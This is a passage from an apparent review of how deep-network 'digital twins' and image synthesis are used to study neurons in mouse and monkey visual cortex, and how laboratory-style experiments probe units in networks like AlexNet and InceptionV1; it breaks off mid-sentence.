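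Their network's average score was 0.556 across all 355 neurons and 0.69 for those that fired more than five spikes per second. Squared, these scores correspond to explaining roughly 31 and 48 percent of the predictable variation. The network beat the simpler models they compared it with, and it worked both for neurons with a preferred orientation and for those without one, which a tuning curve for angle would not have described.

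Kindel and colleagues turned to deep networks because the classical models of simple and complex cells often fail on natural images, as Olshausen and Field had argued. The failure is partly due to how the models are fitted. A spike-triggered average computed from photographs is biased because photographs lack the symmetry of white noise. Researchers can correct for the correlations between neighbouring pixels, and *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the corrected average is equivalent to ordinary linear regression. This correction removes the bias only if the images are otherwise Gaussian, and natural scenes are not, because they contain sharp edges.

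A filter fitted with noise may not suit photographs. Virgili and Marre explain that sensory neurons adapt, so the estimated filter changes with the statistics of the stimuli. One or two filters may also be too few. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (Wu, Rockwell and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings in which many V1 neurons strongly preferred corners, curves or crossing lines to plain edges. The filters also leave out suppression by patterns outside the receptive field, one of the corrections that Rust and Movshon wanted in any standard model.

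### Digital twins

A deep network can represent all these effects if it has enough data, but recordings from one neuron supply very little. Researchers therefore fit many neurons together, using a network with a core whose layers all the neurons share and a small readout for each neuron. Every recording helps train the core, and a new neuron adds only the weights of its readout. Such a network is a digital twin of the recorded neurons. Experimenters can show it any number of images. In inception loops, they use it to compute the image predicted to excite a neuron most, then test that image in the animal.

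The twins in Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, model V1 neurons in three freely moving mice. The first part of the core turns each video frame into 108 numbers. A recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next, then combines five frames into a list h of 512 numbers. The predicted responses of the neurons in mouse m are

ŷ = softplus(Wₘh + bₘ)

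where softplus is a smooth version of replacing negative values with zero. Each neuron has its own row of 512 weights in Wₘ and one constant in bₘ. The readout is therefore a linear-nonlinear model like the two-pixel cell's, except that its input is h instead of the pixels. Its weights are as easy to list as before, but they say little until someone has worked out what the 512 numbers mean.

A common way to model a neuron is to fit a linear readout to the activations of a network trained to recognize objects. Training additional networks on the neural responses can make the model much more accurate. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) recorded from V4 in three monkeys over 44 sessions, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in each. A linear readout from ResNet-50 explained 45 percent of the predictable variation in the median neuron.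 Cowley and colleagues then passed ResNet-50's activations through a set of smaller networks trained on the V4 responses and averaged the results, which explained 60 percent. This model benefited from more sessions, from averaging several networks, and from training images that an algorithm had picked to be informative.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* models 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons with twins whose core, like ResNet-50, learned from images with class labels. Human categories can therefore influence even a model of a monkey's neurons.

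### Has one opaque system replaced another?

Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, asked whether researchers who fit deep networks are replacing one complex system with another without understanding either. Cowley and colleagues raise nearly the same concern. A linear-nonlinear model is itself an explanation, because w is the preferred pattern and changes to the image orthogonal to w don't affect the response. A deep model has no comparable summary. Virgili and Marre add that many different sets of internal filters can give the same predictions, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model's filters correspond to anything in the brain.

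The filters may not be readable. Wu and colleagues found that convolutional networks fitted to V1 neurons often had noisy first-layer filters with no coherent shape. They replaced these with a fixed set of filters learned from natural photographs, which included curves and corners. The new models predicted responses better and needed less data. This is good evidence that these shapes suit V1, but it does not show that each shape exists in a given neuron, because the researchers built the shapes into the model.

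### Reducing the model to a circuit

Tanaka and colleagues answered their own objection by extracting small circuits from a three-layer network. The network predicted how ganglion cells in the salamander's retina respond to films of natural scenes, and it also reproduced several responses to artificial stimuli it was not trained on. One is the omitted-stimulus response, in which the cell fires a large burst when a flash is missing at the end of a regular series. The timing of the burst depends on the interval between the flashes.

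They first calculated how much each of the network's 10,368 first-layer units contributed to the response. They increased the stimulus gradually from a blank screen to full contrast and averaged the output's sensitivity to each unit along the way. A unit's contribution is this average sensitivity multiplied by its filter's output, and the contributions add up exactly to the response. The flashes filled the screen evenly, so all copies of a filter at different positions had the same output. Adding up the contributions from each filter's copies left eight totals, one for each type of filter.

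Three of the eight filters were enough to reproduce the responses. An "off" filter, which responds to darkening, produced the small responses to the flashes. Two "on" filters, which respond to brightening, produced the burst. One of these peaks early and integrates over a long time, so the effects of several quick flashes add up. The other peaks later and reflects only the last flash. The early filter contributes more when the flashes are fast, which makes the burst come earlier.

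Tanaka and colleagues proposed that three kinds of bipolar cell, which carry signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells, play these parts in the retina. This hypothesis was testable, and it seems to have been wrong. As Virgili and Marre recount, Ebert and colleagues showed in 2024 that the key component is an amacrine cell, another retinal neuron, whose inhibitory connections weaken with repeated use. So although the circuit described the network correctly, it was misleading about the retina. Tanaka and colleagues also extracted circuits for three other responses, and those agreed with existing theories. But the omitted-stimulus circuit was the only new mechanism among the four, so it was the hardest test of the method.

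### Compact models of V4

Cowley and colleagues asked whether their V4 model needed all of its 60 million parameters. To shrink it, they collected its predictions for 12 million photographs and, for each neuron, trained a five-layer network to copy them. They then removed filters that contributed little and retrained, stopping when accuracy had fallen by 5 percent. Training on the large model's predictions was essential, because the same small network trained directly on the neural recordings explained only 11 percent of the predictable variation.

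The final compact models had about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large one and a median of 164 filters. They explained 55 percent of the predictable variation, compared with 60 percent for the large model and 45 percent for ResNet-50. In later sessions, V4 neurons responded strongly to images that the compact models predicted would drive them. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), also reports strong compression for V1 and inferotemporal cortex. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. In a summary of that work, Du reports that 70 percent of the variance in V1 was explained and that two convolutional layers are enough in both mice and monkeys.

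With so few filters, Cowley and colleagues could work out how one model detects small dots. They set filters to zero one at a time and checked whether the model still preferred a particular dot size. Removing one filter in the fourth layer eliminated the preference, but no single filter in the third layer was essential. They then removed third-layer filters cumulatively and found that about 10 of the 54 mattered.

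Four of the most important filters respond to curved corners, one for each corner of a dot. If the dot is small, their outputs overlap at one place and add up to a strong response. If the dot is large, the corners are too far apart for the outputs to overlap. Two more filters respond to long edges and inhibit the output, which further suppresses the response to a large dot. A tiny dot produces too little activity for a strong response. The model therefore prefers small dots even though none of these filters is shaped like a dot.

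This explanation is faithful to the compact model, because removing the filters changed the model's behavior in the way the explanation implies. Nobody has yet done the equivalent experiment in a monkey. Cowley and colleagues call the explanation a testable hypothesis about the circuit, and the omitted-stimulus response is a reason to treat it as one. The typical compact model also leaves 45 percent of the predictable variation unexplained, which may involve other mechanisms.

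### Measuring tuning inside the twin

Researchers can also run the older experiments on a twin, in seconds instead of days. Lima and colleagues trained eight kinds of twin on the same mouse recordings, changing only the part of the core that processes single frames. They showed the twins gratings and measured the tuning curves of their internal units. Many units preferred particular orientations, although the training didn't directly reward this. Their average selectivity and preferred stripe widths were broadly similar to published values for mouse V1.

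Lima and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a known property from a layer's activations. One probe identified which of eight orientations a grating had, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125. Twins that predicted neurons better usually gave better probe results, with a correlation of 0.79 across the eight designs. However, one twin had a prediction score of 0.527 and an orientation accuracy of 0.776, while another, built on a network called SqueezeNet, had almost the same prediction score, 0.533, but an orientation accuracy of 0.614. Direction of motion was hard to read from most of the twins. The SqueezeNet twin was among the few clearly above chance, with an accuracy of 0.562 where guessing gives 0.5.

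The two twins predict the mice's neurons about equally well, so we cannot tell from the prediction score which one represents orientation more like the cortex does. A hidden unit's tuning curve may partly reflect the researchers' choice of network design. Tuning curves predicted for the recorded neurons are safer to interpret, because an experimenter can show the animal the same gratings and compare the predicted and measured curves.

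## Can the best stimulus for a neuron be computed and then confirmed in the brain?

A neuron's most exciting image, or MEI, is the image that a digital twin predicts will make the neuron respond most strongly. Trial and error in the animal would almost never find such an image because there are too many possible images. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible versions even if every pixel is either black or white.

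Among images of equal contrast, the best image for a linear-nonlinear model is the filter itself, so no search is needed. The match w·x between the filter w and an image x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. Equal contrast fixes the length of x, so the match is largest when x points in the same direction as w. A deep network has no such formula for its best image, so a computer has to approach it in small steps.

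### The inception loop

Walker, Sinz and eight colleagues (2019) introduced the inception loop. On the first day, they showed each of five awake mice 5,000 different greyscale photographs for half a second each. They showed another 100 photographs ten times each to test their model. They recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse with a microscope, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. They couldn't control each mouse's eye position, pupil size and running, so they measured these and gave them to the model.

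Overnight, they fitted a twin with three shared convolutional layers and a readout for each neuron. It reached 77.8 percent of the maximum accuracy that noise in the recordings allowed. They then computed MEIs for 150 neurons in each mouse by gradient ascent. The computer starts with an image of random noise. It calculates how a small change in each pixel's brightness would alter the predicted response, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this until the image stops changing.

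This procedure tends to add fine speckle that depends on the starting noise. To reduce it, Walker and Sinz blurred the image after each step, using less blur as the search went on. They also averaged the calculation over four networks trained from different random weights.

On later days, they found the same neurons again by matching three-dimensional scans of the tissue, and showed the mice the MEIs. For comparison, they showed each neuron's linear filter, taken from a version of the twin without its nonlinear steps. In one mouse they also tested the best Gabor, a small patch of parallel stripes that fades at the edges, which is the textbook description of what V1 cells prefer. They found the best Gabor by searching the twin, and the best natural patch by searching 5,000 new photographs. All four kinds of image had the same average brightness and contrast, so an MEI could not excite a neuron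 more just by being brighter or having more contrast.

| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Responded more to MEI | Significantly more to MEI | Significantly more to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph containing that patch | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Across the population, the MEIs drove stronger responses than every kind of comparison image, but the result is often less clear for individual neurons. Of the 569 neurons that responded more to their MEI than to their linear filter, only 228 showed a difference that was unlikely to be due to noise.

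The choice of neurons also favoured the MEIs. Walker and Sinz kept neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, then chose the 150 for which the deep network most outperformed the linear model. A random sample of V1 neurons might therefore show a smaller advantage for the MEIs.

Many of the MEIs had sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which a Gabor does not have. Walker and Sinz also used the twin to predict each neuron's responses to the MEIs of all 150 selected neurons in the same mouse, and the predicted and observed responses had an average correlation of 0.68. This is a fairly demanding test, because the twin had learned only from photographs, and deep networks often fail on images unlike their training data.

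The best natural patches closely resembled the MEIs, so such patterns occur in the world. But the twin predicted that only 1.6 percent of natural patches would evoke more than half of a neuron's response to its MEI, and only 0.04 percent would evoke more than three quarters. Ordinary scenes therefore rarely drive a neuron nearly as strongly as its MEI does.

### Why an MEI is not a template

Walker and Sinz tested whether an MEI works as a template, with a neuron's response rising as an image resembles the MEI more closely. They used each MEI as a filter on the 100 test photographs and correlated the output with the neuron's responses. The linear filters predicted the responses better than the MEIs did, even though the MEIs drove the neurons more strongly.

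An invented cell with two pixels shows how both can be true. Suppose its response, relative to its baseline, is

r = x₁ + 2x₁x₂

The second term raises the response when both pixels are bright or both are dark, and lowers it when they differ. Among images of length 1, (1, 0) gives a response of 1. The image (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.8 + 0.96 = 1.76, which is very close to the maximum, so the MEI is about (0.8, 0.6).

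In white noise, however, the second pixel is dark as often as it is bright, so its effect averages out and the best linear filter is (1, 0). Over Gaussian white noise, this filter's output has a correlation of 0.45 with the cell's response, compared with 0.36 when the MEI is the filter. The MEI depends on how the pixels interact at one extreme point, and a linear filter cannot use that interaction to predict responses to other images.

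### Controlling many sites in V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a deep network model of the primate ventral pathway to compute images that pushed the activity of chosen V4 recording sites above naturally occurring levels. Each site's signal comes from one electrode and may include the activity of more than one neuron.

Bashivan and colleagues also tried to control many V4 sites independently, which is a harder test of the model than a single MEI. An image that excites one site may be a strong stimulus for V4 in general. To raise one site's activity without raising that of its neighbours, the model has to be right about how the sites differ, including sites whose receptive fields overlap. They reported better independent control than anyone had achieved before, but called their method "not yet perfect". They expected more accurate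 models to give more accurate control. If they are right, the gap between the intended and actual activity partly reflects the model's errors about V4.

### Evolving images during the recording

An inception loop can fail because the fitted model is wrong. Ponce and colleagues instead used the neuron's own responses to direct the search during recording, with no model of the neuron. Their images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour image. It had learned from more than a million photographs, but it can also produce images unlike any photograph. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes its range as an astronomical number of combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures, many of them reminiscent of objects.

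Each experiment began with 40 pictures based on random grey textures. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the neuron's spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. They kept the ten lists of numbers whose pictures drew the most spikes. They made 30 new lists by combining successful ones and changing some of the numbers at random, then used all 40 lists to produce the next generation of pictures. The search ran for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours. The monkey also saw a fixed set of reference pictures throughout, so the researchers could tell whether the neuron's responses were changing for some other reason.

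Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys. Responses to the evolved pictures changed significantly in 45 of them, with average increases ranging from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the animals. Each site's highest response to an evolved picture differed significantly from its highest response to a reference picture in 25 experiments, and the response to the evolved picture was higher in 24 of those.

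Searches for one neuron's best stimulus on three days all ended with a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Two days after one of these searches, the researchers tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images. Five of the ten images that activated it most strongly showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved pictures help narrow down which features of those photographs mattered, such as the colour and the dark spots. But a person needs to have seen the photographs to recognize a monkey in the brown shape, so language can re-enter the process here too.

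At another site, a natural image evoked about four more spikes per second than the generated images did. It showed a familiar animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. The generator may have been unable to produce anything closer to that photograph, or the search may have stopped too soon.

Units in artificial networks allow a stricter check, because the weights of a first-layer unit determine its best image exactly. Ponce and colleagues found that evolved pictures for such units resembled the true best images. For most of the units they tested in four layers, the evolved picture activated the unit more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later tested the method on artificial units much more extensively than would be practical with real neurons.

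Evolving images needs no fitted model, but a single search uses up the recording session. After researchers fit a digital twin to the data from one session, they can use it to answer many more questions, such as which other images would excite the neuron almost as much as the best one.

### Different images that drive the same neuron

Walker and Sinz started their searches from several noise images and reached much the same most exciting input (MEI) each time. They inferred that the selected cells had few obvious invariances. But gradient ascent searches only for the image that maximizes the response, so it can miss quite different images that excite the cell almost as much.

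Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, searched for those images directly. For each V1 neuron, they computed 20 images that differed as much as possible in their pixels, with the constraint that each image's response, as predicted by the twin, was at least 85 percent of the response to the MEI. They first tested the method on simulated cells with known invariances. For simple cells, the 20 images were nearly identical. For complex cells, they were, as expected, stripes of the same angle and width in shifted positions.

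Some mouse neurons behaved like the simulated simple cells, and a few behaved like the complex ones. Many others showed a pattern that Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance. One part of the receptive field requires a fixed pattern, while the other responds to a particular texture, largely regardless of which piece of the texture appears there.

They then showed the variants to the mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the variants evoked on average 75 percent of the response to the MEI, compared with the 85 percent the twin had predicted. The controls evoked much weaker responses. Randomly altered versions of the MEI evoked only 55 percent of the response to the variants, although their pixels differed less from the MEI than the variants' pixels did. Natural patches that were similarly close to the MEI evoked 63 percent. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes to the image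 rather than any small change.

Ding and colleagues tested the bipartite description by building two sets of new images from it. For the first set, they filled the whole receptive field with random pieces of an optimized texture. For the second, they put the texture in only one part and copied the rest from the MEI. The first set evoked 31 percent of the response to the original variants, and the second evoked 86 percent. If the neurons had tolerated shifts across the whole receptive field, the first set should have evoked a strong response too.

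Both parts of the image matter, but not equally. Blanking the fixed part of an MEI reduced the response to 74 percent, and blanking the textured part reduced it to 33 percent. In the built images, swapping in a texture optimized for another neuron reduced the response to 74 percent. Filling the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55 percent.

Most of the neurons tested this way had especially diverse variants, so the figures do not directly describe a typical V1 cell. However, Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with neurons chosen at random from the about 79 percent of recorded neurons that the twin predicted well, and the results held. They acknowledge that a clean division into two parts is a simple hypothesis and that the parts may interact in ways it leaves out.

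Ding and colleagues also suggested that these neurons may help to separate objects from their backgrounds where the fineness of detail changes. In about three quarters of the neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. When they ran the twins on more than a million patches from photographs of birds, the patches with the highest predicted responses tended to have the bird's outline running between the two parts. The mice did not see these photographs, so the bird result rests on the twins' predictions alone.

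### Images that suppress a neuron

Many neurons fire at a steady rate while the animal looks at a blank grey screen, so an image can lower their firing as well as raise it. An MEI doesn't show which images lower a neuron's firing. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas and colleagues used digital twins of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to synthesize the images predicted to excite each neuron most and least. They also ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response.

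The least exciting images had as much structure as the most exciting ones. Those for V1 neurons contained stripes or textures that differed from the preferred ones in angle, fineness and position, while those for V4 neurons contained other contours, colours or textures. The standard V1 models do not predict this. A simulated simple cell responded least to its preferred stripes with the light and dark bands shifted, and a simulated complex cell responded weakly to many images with no common pattern.

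Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the features that excite a neuron and those that suppress it. If that is right, researchers cannot infer the suppressing feature from the MEI, and two V4 neurons with similar MEIs could respond very differently to other pictures.

The evidence from monkeys is more limited than the evidence from mice because the monkeys never saw the synthesized images. The researchers instead took test photographs that the monkeys had already seen, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4, and picked the one that the twin predicted would excite each neuron least. In neurons whose responses varied smoothly around a raised baseline, the recorded response to that photograph was usually below the baseline. In neurons that responded strongly to only a few images, the twin could not identify the weakest stimulus, because nearly all the responses were already close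 to the baseline.

The predictions of separately trained networks agreed with those of the first twins about which images were most and least exciting. This makes it less likely that the images are quirks of one network, but all the networks learned from the same recordings and could share some errors. Karantzas and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rely heavily on computer experiments.

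They also tested how well a V4 neuron's most and least exciting images predict its responses in between. For each neuron, they used a model of human similarity judgements to score how closely about 200,000 images resembled each of the two. In the neurons with smoothly varying responses, these scores explained 23 percent of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced the two extremes. Adding the suppressing feature therefore makes the description more faithful, but most of the variation in the twin's predictions remains unexplained.

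In *A tale of two tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) support the main claim with separate recordings from primate visual cortex. They found "two-tailed" response distributions, in which some natural images strongly raise a neuron's activity and others lower it.

### Searching two families of images

The generator limits what an evolved image can look like. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured this effect by running two searches at the same recording site. One used DeePSim, the kind of generator used in the earlier experiments, which mostly produces textures without whole objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. In each round, they showed images from both searches in random order, so a change in the monkey's alertness or the recording quality would affect both.

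Wang and Ponce analyzed 154 pairs of searches in two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if it raised the firing rate significantly above its starting level:

| Area | Successful texture searches | Successful object searches |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In V1 and V4, the texture searches also ended with higher firing rates. In posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first stage of the inferotemporal area, the two kinds of search ended at about the same rate. The first object pictures drove V1 neurons harder than the first textures did, but BigGAN had no easy way to improve on those pictures. The two generators also differ in design and training, and Wang and Ponce did not determine which of these differences mattered.

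The two searches could lead to very different labels for the same site. At one inferotemporal site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass. Both images drove the site about equally well. Someone who saw only the second image might call the site a bird detector, but the creature's neck has a curved edge like the one in the texture.

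Wang and Ponce argue that the two pictures usually share a small local feature like this one. The alternative is that the site is polysemantic and responds to two unrelated things. To test these explanations, they estimated which parts of the images best predicted the responses. The resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for two searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, and they accept that some sites may still respond to unrelated features at certain moments.

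In posterior inferotemporal cortex, the evolved textures evoked more firing than the evolved objects from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, but less from 110 milliseconds onwards. The search scored each image by its average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the scores did not capture this change.

Finally, Wang and Ponce checked whether the object searches had reached a peak. They altered the final picture in steps along 10 to 20 independent directions in BigGAN's list of numbers. If the picture is at a peak, any change should lower the response, giving a bell-shaped tuning curve. If the search stopped on a slope, the response should keep rising in one direction, giving a ramp. After searches that raised firing strongly, 52 percent of the significant tuning curves were bell-shaped and 12 percent were ramps. After weaker searches, 25 percent were bell-shaped and 36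 percent were ramps.

A response that rises steadily toward one end of the tested range can therefore have its peak outside that range. This might explain some of the face cells that responded most at one extreme of a cartoon face's proportions. Researchers can also tell that a search has failed if a small change to the image it found makes the neuron fire more.

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial networks. The texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the last, which sorts images into object classes. The gap was smaller in the deepest layers, but no network responded to the two families of images as evenly as posterior inferotemporal cortex did.

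## What do laboratory stimuli reveal about units in artificial networks?

Pasupathy and Connor had to show each silhouette several times to average out the noise in V4 responses, and their final sample was 109 neurons. An artificial network responds identically each time it processes the same picture, and an experimenter can record every unit and read every weight. Pospisil and colleagues took advantage of this in 2018 by showing the same silhouettes to AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

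### The V4 shapes in AlexNet

AlexNet has more than 1.5 million units, but most are copies of one another at different image positions. Pospisil and colleagues kept one copy of each, which left 22,096. They counted a unit again after each processing step, such as replacing negative values with zero, so the network has only 10,568 distinct filters.

They drew the shapes in white on black, small enough to fit inside the receptive fields of every layer after the first. About 13 percent of units responded to none of the shapes, and another 7 percent responded to only one. They excluded units whose responses were concentrated on fewer shapes, or spread more evenly, than those of any V4 neuron. They fitted Pasupathy and Connor's curvature model to the rest. This model predicts a response from the single piece of outline that best matches a preferred curvature and position. For each unit, they tried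 16 values for each of the model's four tuning parameters, or 65,536 combinations, and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

For unit 113 in the second layer, the correlation was 0.78. Its fitted preference was for a sharp point at the upper left, and the eight shapes that activated it most all had one. From the second layer onwards, every layer's median correlation was somewhat higher than V4's. But noise lowers the correlations of neurons and not those of units, and after a correction for noise, V4 had a higher median than any layer. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only 14 percent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none had a correlation as high as the highest in the trained network.

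V4 neurons also keep their shape preferences when the shapes move within the receptive field. To measure this invariance, Pospisil and colleagues showed the shapes at many positions and calculated

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ) SD(pⱼ)

where pᵢ lists a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, Cov is the covariance, SD is the standard deviation, and the sums run over all pairs of positions. With only two positions, this is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means that the unit prefers the same shapes everywhere, and 0 means that its preferences at different positions are unrelated.

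Unit 113 scored 0.70. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, it still responded at 87 percent of its maximum, but its preferences were almost unrelated to those at the centre. The description "sharp point at the upper left" is therefore inaccurate even a short distance from the centre. Only the last four of the eight layers had median scores close to or above the median for 39 V4 neurons from another experiment. The untrained network scored much lower, so convolution alone doesn't produce this invariance to position.

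Unit 3591 in the seventh layer did best on the two measures together, with a correlation of 0.77 and an invariance score of 0.91. The highest values in V4 were 0.80 and 0.97, from different neurons. Pospisil and colleagues set no cutoff for calling a unit V4-like, so they give no single percentage of such units. In their reply to reviewers, they wrote that only a minority of units matched once they also considered invariance and responses to photographs.

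### What does a match with V4 prove?

The reviewers were not sure that the match proved much, writing that the study seemingly "has to work out the way that it did". Brains and networks both learn from natural images, where the borders of objects matter, and engineers designed convolutional networks to tolerate changes of position. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had probably never seen most of AlexNet's categories. They also pointed to the untrained network's poor invariance, which is more convincing because it comes from a control experiment.

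Even a surprising match would not show that a unit and a neuron detect the same thing. Pospisil and colleagues found which of 50,000 photographs most activated the units that most resembled V4 neurons. Unit 113 responded most to lines at one particular angle. The curvature model had fitted its responses to the silhouettes because the shapes with a point at the upper left also had long edges at that angle, but the unit was not detecting the boundaries of objects.

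Units in the third to fifth layers fitted the boundary description better. One responded to the lower edge of pale objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to the pointed tops of wolf ears and steeples. In the last layers, shape seemed to be only one of several properties that units responded to. Among the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph activated a unit about twice as strongly as the best silhouette in layers two to four. The ratio rose to between four and five in layers six and seven, and to more than eight in the final layer.

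Pospisil and colleagues also looked for the AlexNet unit that best predicted each of the 109 V4 neurons, and compared it with the curvature model on held-out shapes. The curvature model did better for 56 neurons and an AlexNet unit for 53, but the difference was significant for only 21. The best of thousands of units therefore predicted a neuron about as well as the curvature model, a five-parameter equation that is much easier to understand.

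### Four claims about curve detectors

Olah and colleagues had argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights, and the curve detectors of InceptionV1 became the most thoroughly studied example. The OpenAI team expected to spend a week on ten of these units, all in one layer, but spent months. They divided the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims:

- **Causality:** the units respond to curves themselves, not to something that tends to appear with curves.
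- **Generality:** they respond to many kinds of curve, with different radii, colours, brightnesses and textures.
- **Purity:** they have no important second function.
- **Family:** together, they cover every orientation.

The photographs that most activate a unit cannot, on their own, establish what causes it to activate. For example, many of the photographs that most activate unit 379, one of the detectors, show clocks, so a person might label it a clock detector. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the team multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to unit 379, then turned the results into pictures. These showed that the unit was responding to curves in the photographs.

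To test how general the units' responses were, the researchers drew curves and varied their orientation and radius. The strongest activations were as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. The units responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones. The researchers' explanation was that a tighter curve contains more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains all of them.

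The detectors also respond somewhat to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with edges at suitable angles. The team tested this with pairs of straight lines that met at a corner. A unit responded when either line ran along the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. The team then rounded the corner in several steps, and the strongest activation increased with each one. This is good evidence that the units prefer curves to corners, although a strong enough edge could activate them more than a faint curve.

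Drawings of curves and corners cannot show whether a unit also responds to something quite different, such as fur. To check for such responses, one member of the team sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing the activations: curves near the preferred orientation, imperfect curves, no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. The images came in equal numbers from each range of activation, so the sample included many of the rare images that produce strong responses. Nearly all the images with strong activations contained suitable curves, but many with weak activations did not.

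Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the team weighted each activation range by its contribution to the unit's average activation. Suppose 90 of 100 images leave a unit at 0, nine give 10 and one gives 200. The strong response contributes 200 of the total 290, or 69 percent, although ten images activate the unit. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves together contributed 55 percent of the average activation.

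The other 45 percent is the weakest point in the case for purity. The team attributed it to labeling errors and noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. Their pictures of what activated the unit showed faint curves in many images the labeler had put in the "no curve" group. But the people who found these curves knew what they were looking for, which is the problem that blind labeling avoids. The evidence makes a common second function unlikely but does not show that every weak response comes from a curve.

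The ten units only partly form a family that covers every orientation. Each has its own preferred orientation, but their combined tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, which filled earlier gaps. The network's curve features therefore cover the orientations more completely than its single curve-detecting units do.

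### Small changes with large effects

In the drawings, a barely visible change in a curve's orientation or radius sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations. Simpler units in the network's second layer, which respond to patches of stripes, were fragile in the same way. The team varied only these two properties and suspected that changing individual pixels could have even worse effects.

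An experimenter who measured a unit's response every 10 degrees could miss jumps between those angles and draw a smooth tuning curve through the points. The curve would describe the unit's general preference correctly but could be badly wrong about a particular drawing at an angle in between. The evidence for curve detection therefore supports a claim about the overall pattern of responses more strongly than a claim about any single image.

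### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The hand-built copy of the curve detectors was a stricter test of the team's understanding. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) first worked out from InceptionV1's weights how its early layers build curve detectors from line and edge detectors. They then chose the copy's weights to follow the main ideas of this algorithm, with no training.

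For example, a simplified arch detector adds the outputs of units that detect a rising line on the left, a horizontal line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It subtracts the outputs of units that detect lines at conflicting angles. A straight horizontal line matches only the middle part, and an upside-down arch has its sloping lines on the wrong sides, so both give a lower total than an arch.

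Cammarata and colleagues tested the hand-built units with drawn curves and found that their responses were close to those of the original curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations. This match is stronger evidence that they understood the algorithm than another set of exemplars would be, because someone who misunderstood it would be unlikely to choose weights that worked.

A different algorithm could in principle produce the same tuning, just as the Reichardt and motion energy models can give the same output. This is less of a concern here than in the brain, because Cammarata and colleagues had inferred the algorithm from the weights. The comparison is also weak evidence about purity, because a hand-built unit could match the original on every drawn curve but respond differently to a photograph of fur.

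### The experimenter still has to guess

An experimenter with complete access to a network still has to decide which property to vary. The OpenAI team drew curves because synthesized images and exemplars had already suggested curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in InceptionV1 that seem to detect a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. Researchers found them while cataloguing the early layers and had not expected such a feature, so it is hard to see why anyone would have designed stimuli for it beforehand.

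A poor guess can also produce a misleading result. Unit 406, in the layer after the ten curve detectors, appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles, which is puzzling. Photographs show that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the extra responses. "Tilted circle" is therefore a better description than "upward curve", though drawings of curves alone would not have suggested it.

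Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to find the right properties automatically. They call a property a tuning dimension if it accounts for much of the variation in a group of units. Orientation is one for the curve detectors. Their method has three steps:

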